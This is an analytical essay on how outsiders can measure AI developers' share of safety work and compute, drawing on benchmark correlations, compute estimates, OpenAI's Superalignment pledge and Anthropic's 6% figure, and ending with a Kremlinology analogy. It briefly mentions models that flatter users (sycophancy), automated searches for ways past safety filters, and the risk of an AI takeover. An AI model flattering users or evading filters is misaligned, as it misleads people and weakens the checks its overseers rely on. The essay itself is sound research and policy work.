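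Developers also test whether their models have dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a team that tries to find the full extent of what models can do, to produce prototype defences and evidence of emerging risks. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to track risks from the ability to develop new capabilities safely. On that distinction, a test improves safety only when someone acts on the result. A hacking test also partly measures programming skill, which the company would want to measure for its customers. A narrow count of safety work would include only tests with no such commercial use.

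Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Under the narrow definition, research into better filters counts as safety work, but running them is a cost of serving customers, like a bank's fraud checks. One completed goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* would qualify as research. The company built an automated system that looks for ways past its filters, and compared it with programmes that had paid outsiders to do the same with its biological weapons filters.

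A hypothetical laboratory with 100 staff shows how much the definition of safety work matters. Five people test for dangerous abilities, and two of them run tests that have no commercial use. Ten others work on filters, but only one of them does research.

| Activity | Staff | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Interpretability research | 5 | 5 | 5 |
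| Testing for dangerous abilities | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Filtering harmful requests | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Everything else | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 8 | 40 |

The safety share is 8% under the narrow definition and 40% under the broad one. The gap can widen further if the analyst leaves some staff out of the total. If 30 of the other 60 people work in sales, law and administration, excluding them raises the broad share to 40 out of 70, or 57%.

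An analyst who always used the same definition could still rank companies in the wrong order. A rival of the same size might have 12 interpretability researchers, three people running tests with no commercial use, and five people on instruction training. It would look almost twice as committed to safety as the first laboratory on the narrow count, with a 15% share, but half as committed on the broad count, with a 20% share.

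The broad and narrow shares can also move in opposite directions. If the first laboratory hires ten more people for instruction training, its broad share rises from 40% to about 45%, while its narrow share falls from 8% to about 7%.

### Checking safety benchmarks against general ability

A group led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried to use measurement instead of argument to draw the boundary between safety and capabilities work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. The title is the group's term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

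They first collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

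The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. They called any correlation under 40% low.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
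| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
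| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Researchers had used QuALITY and GPQA, which may look out of place, in experiments on how people can supervise models that know more than they do.

The negative figures are more informative about priorities than the small positive ones. A developer could raise its ETHICS score mostly by training a bigger model, but more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so reducing flattery took separate work.

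Two measures of calibration can differ in whether improving them counts as safety work. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also rewards being right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident gets a better score than one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, although both are perfectly calibrated.

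One objection is that big companies may spend more on both safety and capabilities, which would produce a correlation even if the two kinds of work were unrelated. Results for base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants, partly answer this, since TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability and MT-Bench 64.2%. The low correlations are less certain than they look, because with 26 models, chance could easily move a figure like 33% by nearly 20 points either way, and models from the same family aren't really independent.

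A high correlation also doesn't show that a particular project was capabilities work. A team could make one model more truthful without making it more capable, and this would barely change a correlation measured across dozens of models. The method can't classify work that has no benchmark, which includes much of interpretability.

The exact correlations are now out of date, because they come from models of the Llama 3 and Mixtral generation. Later work has looked more at how the overlap affects rules about compute. In Gan's simulations, a developer loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well the safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability.

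### Classifying compute

Westover and Sheffield's November 2026 proposal for a compute limit draws the boundary by defining capabilities activities. It exempts some other work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The exemptions leave companies compute for safety and also let outsiders keep using the models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

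The definition also has to withstand relabelling, and cutting the compute it covers should substantially slow AI progress. It should be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities. If the exemptions for safety and product work make agreement too hard, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both.

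Their preference for overcounting capabilities work makes sense if the goal is to slow AI down, and so does their view that the definition's treatment of low-compute work hardly matters. But both choices make the results a poor measure of priorities. If a company classified its work honestly, an outsider who treated the exempt safety compute as its whole safety effort would probably underestimate that effort. A safety team of ten that rarely used compute would hardly appear in the results, though it would make up a tenth of the invented laboratory's staff.

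A limit of this kind could also change what companies do. Suppose a company may spend at most 20 units on capabilities, and one of its safety projects also makes models slightly more capable. The project has to compete for those 20 units with experiments that improve capabilities much more, so the company has a reason to drop it.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, similarly count compute as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. In their invented example of a company's disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute, other research takes 4%, and filters that check for misuse take another 4%. An analyst could report a safety share of 4% by counting only the other research, 8% by including the filters, or about 6% by taking the other research as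 a share of research compute alone.

### Is safety undercounted or overcounted?

One side of the main dispute holds that outsiders miss most safety work because it is built into ordinary product work. Few people would judge a car maker's concern for safety by the size of its safety department, since the engineers who design the brakes work elsewhere. AI developers often reduce harm in the same later stage of training that improves their products. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes this stage as a way to improve a model's reasoning or to stop it from answering malicious requests. An analyst who counts the whole stage as capabilities work gives a company no credit for making its ordinary models much safer.

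The other side holds that companies apply the label "safety" to work they would do anyway. Ren and colleagues set out the argument that "alignment", which is supposed to mean making AI systems pursue what people intend, has in practice come to mean satisfying customers who want code completed and documents summarised. They also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety measure. The questions in that part contain enough information to settle the answer, so they mostly test reading comprehension, and the benchmark's makers included them only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

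The two sides partly answer different questions. A sprinkler that a factory installs only because its insurer insists will still put out a fire, so someone assessing the factory's safety should count it. But it is weak evidence of how the owner weighs safety against profit. Likewise, an AI developer's priorities show only when it can't fully serve both safety and profit. The narrow definition is therefore the better starting point for inferring priorities, although it misses choices that developers make within mixed work. For example, if extra training would make a model refuse more dangerous requests but also annoy paying customers, the amount of training the developer chooses is good evidence of its priorities, even though the whole project may be classed as product development.

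Experiments could help settle the factual part of the disagreement. A developer could train two versions of a small model, one with a disputed component and one without. If removing the component raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 20% without changing the coding score, critics would find it hard to call it capabilities work. If removing it cut the coding score by 15 points and barely changed the rate of harmful answers, the safety label would look doubtful. The test would still miss benefits that appear only in future models, which are the aim of much safety research.

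Descriptions of individual projects would help too. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If the fraction were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise the project as mislabelled, which is hard when the company wrote the description.

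An auditor who samples only projects labelled as safety work can find out only whether the label is applied too broadly. To find out whether safety work is undercounted, the auditor would also have to sample projects labelled as capabilities work and look for any that make the models safer.

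## Compute and money at AI developers

Outsiders need to know roughly how much compute a developer has before they can work out what share of it goes to safety. They estimate the total by counting hardware and converting it into a common unit, much as the CIA did with Soviet forces.

### Counting chips from power and rent

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group does this for five developers. The unit is the H100 equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that performs 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100s.

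OpenAI has disclosed that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate how many chips this represents, Epoch AI assumes that each year's addition consisted of Nvidia chips in the proportions Nvidia had recently sold them, then divides the power by what each type of chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draws. The mix of chips matters a lot, because 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 H100s, or enough newer GB200 chips to match the computing power of about 121,000 H100s.

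The power method gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI also converted the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on rented computing in 2025 into H100 equivalents at market prices, and got 1.64 million. This agreement is reassuring but may be partly luck, because the estimates are further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from the power method and 506,000 from the spending method.

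The evidence about Anthropic is thinner. It reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, so by the end of 2024 it was probably spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, that would rent about 209,000 H100 equivalents for a full year, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. The memo is a questionable source because it comes from a rival, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips, which could explain the difference. Epoch AI's information about Amazon's data centres for Anthropic is also consistent with a total of more than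 a million H100 equivalents.

It is also unclear whether to count the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run these developers' models for their own cloud customers. The choice can change an estimate by 10 to 25%. Excluding them may be better for inferring priorities, because a developer can't choose to use chips it doesn't control for safety research.

None of these estimates divides compute between safety and capabilities, and an outsider couldn't find the safety part by subtracting the other uses, because the totals are too uncertain. If OpenAI had given safety 6% of its compute at the end of 2025, that would have been about 104,000 H100 equivalents, but the 90% range for its total compute is 940,000 H100 equivalents wide.

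### Experiments and final training runs

Some outside estimates divide a developer's research spending, though not by purpose. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) separated the training run that produces a released model from everything before it, such as running small experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models the company never releases.

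They took R&D compute spending from earlier estimates for OpenAI, and from the share-listing documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They then estimated the cost of each final run as

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. For example, a run might need 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ per second. At 25% utilisation it takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. If utilisation is only 15%, the cost rises to about $3.7 million.

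| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share in final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%, but this is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make the same runs cost more. But the errors would have to be very large for final runs to make up most of the spending at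 any of these companies.

Safety work could fall on either side of this division. A study of why models deceive people would count as an experiment, while training a released model to refuse dangerous requests would count as part of its final run. OpenAI could have used 1% or 30% of its 2024 R&D compute for safety without changing the 9.6% figure.

The division shows how much the choice of denominator matters. If OpenAI had spent $50 million of compute on safety in 2024, a spokesman could have described it as about a tenth of the cost of final training runs, even though it was only 1% of R&D compute. The division also weakens the possible excuse that raising a low safety share would mean giving up the next model. A tenth of the R&D compute that OpenAI spent outside final runs would have been about $450 million, nearly as much as the final runs cost.

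### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Denain and Wu hoped that share listings by the largest American developers would provide better data. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 provides better data, but mainly about customers. From the company's accounts, Gan calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38% of its compute spending, leaving at least 62 to 73% for other uses, including research. The accounting rules don't require a separate line for safety. For the safety share in his comparison, Gan used an estimate Anthropic had published in September.

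Anthropic's prospectus is more useful for judging whether the share of compute that goes to safety would reveal anything about the company's priorities. In it, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, and states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. These are close to the conditions required to infer priorities from choices (revealed preference), because every chip-hour a safety team gets is one that another team or a customer wanted.

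The pool of compute is probably less flexible over long periods. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts, well before using it, and warns investors that it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. But this affects the size of the pool more than how Anthropic divides it in any given week.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after both of its leaders resigned.

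*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. According to the sources, senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although it did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

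The wording was ambiguous. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The percentage applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its compute kept growing after that. The table's figures are based on the assumption that OpenAI had secured about 0.2 gigawatts by then, the amount it was using at the end of that year. "Secured" may have included chips on order, in which case every figure would be higher.

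| Reading of the pledge | Power for the team | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 40 megawatts | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% in every year | 10 megawatts | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 1% a year, with the rest in the fourth year | 2 megawatts at first | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving the team only about 2% of its compute by the end of 2025. People who remember the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's compute greatly overstate what it promised.

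Kahn's evidence that OpenAI broke its promise came from sources who were anonymous, mostly because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and who may well have sympathised with the team. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. But Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had already written publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the shortage had been there from the beginning. The sources' disagreement about the cause makes it a little less likely that they had agreed on a story.

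Under the third interpretation, though, OpenAI hadn't broken its promise by May 2024, because most of the compute wasn't due until the fourth year. A promise constrains a company only if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it, and this one had no public schedule.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by thanking him and writing that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They emphasised testing the models under development over theoretical work on future ones. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed, as it had said in July 2023, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This wording is more demanding in that it also covers computing power acquired after July 2023, and OpenAI's computing power grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But it is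 also much easier to meet, because safety efforts across the company could include training models to follow instructions, in which case OpenAI might have met the target without reallocating any computing power.

OpenAI's refusals of Superalignment's flex requests are better evidence of its priorities than its failure to provide the promised 20% of compute. Managers were deciding privately who should get the next unit of compute, and they knew the consequences. But the refusal rates for other teams, which are needed for comparison, are missing. Rejecting 80% of requests from Superalignment and 30% from product teams would show that safety was a low priority, whereas rejecting 80% from every team would show only that OpenAI was short of chips.

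### Anthropic's 6%

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic attributed about 6% of its AI research and development compute to safety work over 13–20 July. The company published this estimate on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together.

The denominator leaves out compute that serves customers. If research used all of the 62 to 73% of compute that didn't go to customers, safety got about 4% of total compute. This conversion is rough because it combines one week's chip use with financial accounts that cover a longer period, and because some of the compute that didn't go to customers was for internal uses other than research.

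The numerator depends on how broadly Anthropic defines safety work, and a single week may be unrepresentative. Suppose a developer uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, and does them all in ten weeks of the year. Those runs would take about half of its R&D compute in those weeks. If safety teams got an eighth of the remaining compute all year, their share would be 6% in a training week but about 11% for the whole year. A week in which safety teams ran an unusually large experiment could instead overstate their share. Weekly figures would show how much the share normally varies.

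One reason to take the number seriously anyway is that a company that wanted to look devoted to safety would hardly have invented 6% when its best-known rival had once promised 20%. But a low share also supports Amodei's argument that competition prevents developers from doing more, so the figure partly serves Anthropic's interests. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have about as much access as its own risk assessors and would monitor this measure among others. If they publish their findings, outsiders will no longer have to judge the figure by guessing at the company's motives.

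Figures from other developers are hard to compare with Anthropic's 6%, which is an estimate of past use. OpenAI's 20% was a promise about future use. IBM's breakdown of the cost of a model has no item for safety. Denain and Wu got totals for R&D compute from the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, but not the share used for safety.

### Does safety research need less compute?

A developer that gives safety research a low share of its compute can argue that such research needs less compute than capabilities research. A researcher looking for signs of deception in a finished model may need only a few chips, whereas one testing whether a new training method works at scale may need thousands.

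Some safety projects are cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours and closed 97% of the performance gap they were given. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The compute cost roughly $18,000. At the rate Josh You estimates for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure about every 14 seconds.

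Safety teams may still have less compute than they could use, even when each project costs little. The number of people available usually limits how many cheap projects get done, but Claude did most of the work on this one. Ten thousand projects of this size would cost $180 million, so if there are enough good problems to work on, the limit becomes how much compute the company will pay for. Anthropic also chose to publish this example, and a project that used $50 million of compute and found nothing would probably have attracted less coverage.

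OpenAI's Superalignment team is evidence against the defence. It had about 25 people, and members said a lack of compute held back their work. The team studied how to control very capable models, which is hard to study without running them.

It's possible to work out how much less compute safety research would have to need. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

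labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

A company that wants the most progress for its money would then spend 45% of its research budget on compute and 55% on labour. Tadepalli doesn't apply the model to safety research. The table shows what a 6% share of compute would imply if safety research followed the same form with a smaller exponent on compute, and all other research had an exponent of 0.45.

| Compute exponent in safety research | Safety's share of compute | Safety's share of all research money | Safety's share of spending on research labour |
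|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 13% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 36% | 50% |

If safety research depends on compute less than half as much as other research does, 6% of the compute is consistent with about 13% of the money. Critics who quote the 6% as if it were the whole safety budget are probably understating the effort. But the company could be spending a third or more of its research money on safety only if compute contributed almost nothing to safety research.

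The last column can be used to test the defence that safety mostly needs people. That defence can explain a 6% compute share at a company where safety researchers account for 17% of the research payroll, but not at one where they account for about 6%.

The defence should also weaken over time. Tadepalli's "labour" includes work by AI, which runs on compute. As AI agents replace human researchers, more of the spending on labour becomes spending on compute, in safety research and elsewhere. If agents did all the research, safety's share of compute would be about the same as its share of spending, whatever the exponents.

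### Proposed minimum shares

Whether 6% is low depends on what it should be compared with. Several groups have proposed a minimum, but they don't all measure the same thing.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the US government could require developers to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety work, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. Gan reports that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

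| Standard or figure | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least 33% | R&D budgets |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | At least 25% | All compute |
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | 6% | R&D compute |

Anthropic uses about 4% of all its compute for safety, so that share would need to rise roughly sixfold to meet the 25% minimum. The comparison with a third of the R&D budget is less clear, because budgets cover pay as well as compute. If safety research has a compute exponent of 0.2, a company that spent a third of its research money on safety would use about 18% of its research compute for it. Anthropic's 6% would be a third of that, rather than the fifth or sixth obtained by comparing 6% directly with a third.

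Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors check only whether a company publishes all the code and results from the compute it reports as safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company could still use the compute to improve its models, but its competitors would get the improvements too. This is a clever way to discourage relabelling, but it makes the reported figure less informative about priorities. A company could satisfy the auditors by spending 25% of its compute on published work that did little for safety. Some useful safety research is also dangerous to publish, such as a detailed study of how to get past a model's filters.

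Limiting capabilities research wouldn't necessarily increase safety research much. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. In their invented example of a company that slows down, most of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for other research rises only from 4% to 11%.

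Any minimum would need a way to measure compliance. Dean and Larsen argue that a robust audit could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the audit would be accurate enough to enforce a cap on capabilities research, but its error could exceed everything Anthropic appears to spend on safety.

### Where extra safety compute could come from

A developer that wants to triple its safety compute has to take the extra compute from customers or from capabilities research. Gan compares the cost of these two options by modelling a single developer whose compute doubles every six months. The model covers an 18-month takeoff period, which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper,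 defines these two milestones.

At the start, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The speed of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets. Halving the capabilities share therefore slows that research to about 71% of its original speed and delays the second milestone by 4.1 months. The delay would be longer if the developer's compute weren't growing.

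The risk of catastrophe, by which Gan means a permanent loss of human control over AI, has two sources. Some risk builds up with every month that people run a capable model, and some comes with each step to a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both. It accumulates at a rate proportional to

½ + ½·√(s/5),

where s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety. The first half stands for what the developer learns without dedicated compute, for example by watching how its existing models behave. This assumption has a large effect on how much a minimum share would achieve. The table compares it with the alternative that all learning needs dedicated compute.

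| Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning if half needs no dedicated compute | Speed of learning if all of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 15% | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 2.24 |

An increase from 5% to 25%, about what Lifland and colleagues propose, makes learning 62% faster under Gan's assumption and more than twice as fast under the other assumption.

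In the main case, the model's regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers' share at a constant rate, this limit allows safety's share to rise from 5% to 14.8%, while customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%.

The next unit of safety compute could then come from either capabilities research or customers. A unit taken from capabilities research reduces the hazard 25% more than one taken from customers, because it delays each new capability and gives safety researchers more time to learn before it arrives. But it also makes customers wait longer for the finished system, and for the chips that capabilities research will no longer need once development is complete.

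The answer therefore depends on whether customers could use those chips. If they could use all of them, moving compute away from customers reduces the hazard by 0.084 for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for slowing capabilities research. If they could use none, the figure for capabilities research rises to 0.111, making it the better source. The two sources are equal if customers end up with 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff period.

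The larger the sacrifice, the stronger the case for making it by slowing capabilities research, because each further unit of compute is worth more to customers when they have less left. When the limit on lost services reaches 34.5%, slowing capabilities research loses less value than cutting customer services, even if customers could use every chip it frees.

Gan argues that capabilities research may already be the cheaper source at a real company. In the model, it becomes cheaper once it takes about 64% of all compute, even if customers could use everything afterwards. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending was for something other than paying customers, but this includes safety research and other internal uses. If 6% of that 73% was for safety work and the rest was for capabilities research, capabilities research took at least about 69% of the total, which is above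 the threshold. If customers took up to 38%, the other end of Gan's range, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 58%, which is below the threshold and so doesn't settle the question.

The risk figures in the model are assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues' group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that chance to 40%, which makes safety research quite effective from the outset. If the initial chance is 25% instead, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold stays the same. The conclusion about whose compute should go to safety research therefore depends less on how dangerous AI is than on what customers would do with more chips.

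The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, that the regulator can see and enforce how the developer uses its compute, and that the developer has no aims of its own. Because of the last assumption, the model can't explain why a company chose 6%. It can only help judge what a different choice would achieve, and the most important unknown in that judgement is how much safety teams learn from additional compute. A developer could find out by approving a random half of those teams' requests for extra compute and comparing what the two groups produce.

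## Rank and promotion in closed regimes

Some regimes hide their budgets but reveal their personnel decisions every day. Soviet officials had to know whom to obey, so newspapers printed the leaders' names and titles, and photographs showed them side by side at parades. Kremlinologists used this material to work out who was gaining power. Many then tried to infer what those leaders would do with that power, which was much harder.

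### How analysts read rank

An analyst first has to learn what is routine. If *Pravda*, the party newspaper, always lists the members of the top committee alphabetically, a name out of order may mean something. This once happened with Andrei Kirilenko's name. Shryock writes in *For an Eclectic Sovietology*, an essay for fellow intelligence analysts, that readers spotted it quickly but nobody could explain it, and they concluded only that it was unusual and must have meant something.

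Photographs, broadcasts and portraits can also be informative. In the Los Angeles Times' *Focus on Succession*, the Soviet specialist Thane Gustafson describes checking who is in newspaper pictures and tracking television coverage. Malcolm Toon, a former ambassador to Moscow, recalled that in October 1964 an embassy officer in Red Square saw a large portrait of Nikita Khrushchev go up at about 6 p.m. and come down an hour later, when Khrushchev had just lost his job.

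An absence can be a clue when a leader's colleagues are all present. The other Soviet leaders arrested Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, on 26 June 1953 and went to the opera without him the next day. A chronology partly reproduced in the CIA's *The Caesar, Polo, and Esau Papers* notes his absence and unusual movements of military vehicles in Moscow. An alert observer could have suspected Beria's fall almost two weeks before the official announcement on 10 July. His absence from the opera could not have helped anyone predict the arrest, which Rush thought had probably surprised important groups within the Soviet leadership itself.

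Differences in wording require the most patience. Suppose five leaders speak at an anniversary and praise "the Central Committee, headed by Comrade X", while a sixth praises only "the Central Committee". The omission means little if the sixth has never used the longer phrase, but much more if he used it last year. Harry Gelman, a former CIA analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that he found it very informative when a leader said "certain circles" held a mistaken view, because it showed a real argument was going on.

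### Khrushchev's title and a telegram from New Zealand

Rush's 1958 paper, *A Neglected Source of Evidence*, explains how he drew conclusions from such details. In May 1955 *Pravda* began to capitalise Khrushchev's party title, printing "First secretary" instead of "first secretary". Rush inferred that Khrushchev's authority was growing. He admitted that the gap between this evidence and his conclusion could hardly have been greater.

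Rush's research had started with a different detail, a telegram that the Soviet press published on 3 November 1955. Its sender, a New Zealand official named Holyoake, had mistakenly addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary", Stalin's old title, and Soviet editors had chosen to print the mistake. Rush hypothesised that Khrushchev was using the telegram to bid for Stalin's office and the powers that went with it.

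If this was right, Stalin's title should have been a sensitive subject since his death in March 1953, and Khrushchev's own title even more so. Rush therefore searched Soviet publications for signs of this. Stalin's obituaries had not mentioned the title of general secretary, and Soviet newspapers had not printed it between his death and the telegram. Soviet reference works gave conflicting accounts of whether Stalin had given up the post in 1952. A few weeks after the telegram, the party journal *Kommunist* mentioned, for the first time since his death, that he had held it. Rush discovered the capital letter during the same search.

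Rush thought that a hypothesis gained support if it led to important new evidence, and lost support if the search found nothing. He thought later events were in some ways a better test. In 1956 the Central Committee elected Khrushchev "First secretary", with a capital F, and in March 1958 he also became premier. Stalin and Malenkov had put their government title before their party title when they held both. Khrushchev reversed the order, which Rush took as a sign that he wanted the party to remain supreme.

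These events are better evidence that Khrushchev was gaining power than that the story about the telegram is true. Khrushchev never took the title of general secretary, which Leonid Brezhnev revived in 1966. The long silence about the title also has another explanation, since all Stalin's successors had reasons to play down an office that had once given one man control over them.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Khrushchev is gaining power, and that the capital letter would appear in *Pravda* with a probability of 20% if he is and 5% if he isn't. After seeing it, she should raise her estimate to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.035), or about 63%. If the second probability is 15% instead, her estimate should rise only to about 36%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often *Pravda* changed a capital letter for no political reason, which nobody knew. Someone who tracks 100 details,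 each with a 2% chance of changing by accident in a given year, should expect two meaningless changes a year.

Rush imagined an evaluator in December 1955 who believed that Khrushchev was content to speak for a collective leadership. The evaluator had evidence for this, including reports that Khrushchev's colleagues showed him no special deference in front of Western officials. Rush asked only that the evaluator either find a plausible alternative explanation for the telegram and the capital letter or become less confident. This seems reasonable, provided that the evaluator can sometimes attribute such details to the typesetter.

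### What each school failed to see

Shryock was less impressed by the capital letter, because analysts could already see signs of Khrushchev's rise in almost every area of Soviet life and hadn't needed it to reach the right conclusion. He accepted that hidden messages were occasionally useful, but complained that the specialists who read them had come to scorn every source except the Soviet press.

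Shryock also criticised analysts who studied biographies for assuming that two officials who came from the same place, or had once worked in the same city, were permanent allies. Some linked two men through Leningrad even if one had served there ten years before the other. He accused the political scientists of "power fixation", the belief that all politics is a struggle for power.

The Austrian State Treaty of 1955, under which Soviet troops left Austria, surprised almost everyone. Kremlinologists knew that Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were at odds, but they looked only for signs of who was winning and didn't connect the quarrel with foreign policy. Political scientists followed foreign policy but didn't know about the quarrel, and they were sure that Moscow would never retreat on anything. Shryock thought the two groups might have anticipated the treaty if they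 had talked to each other.

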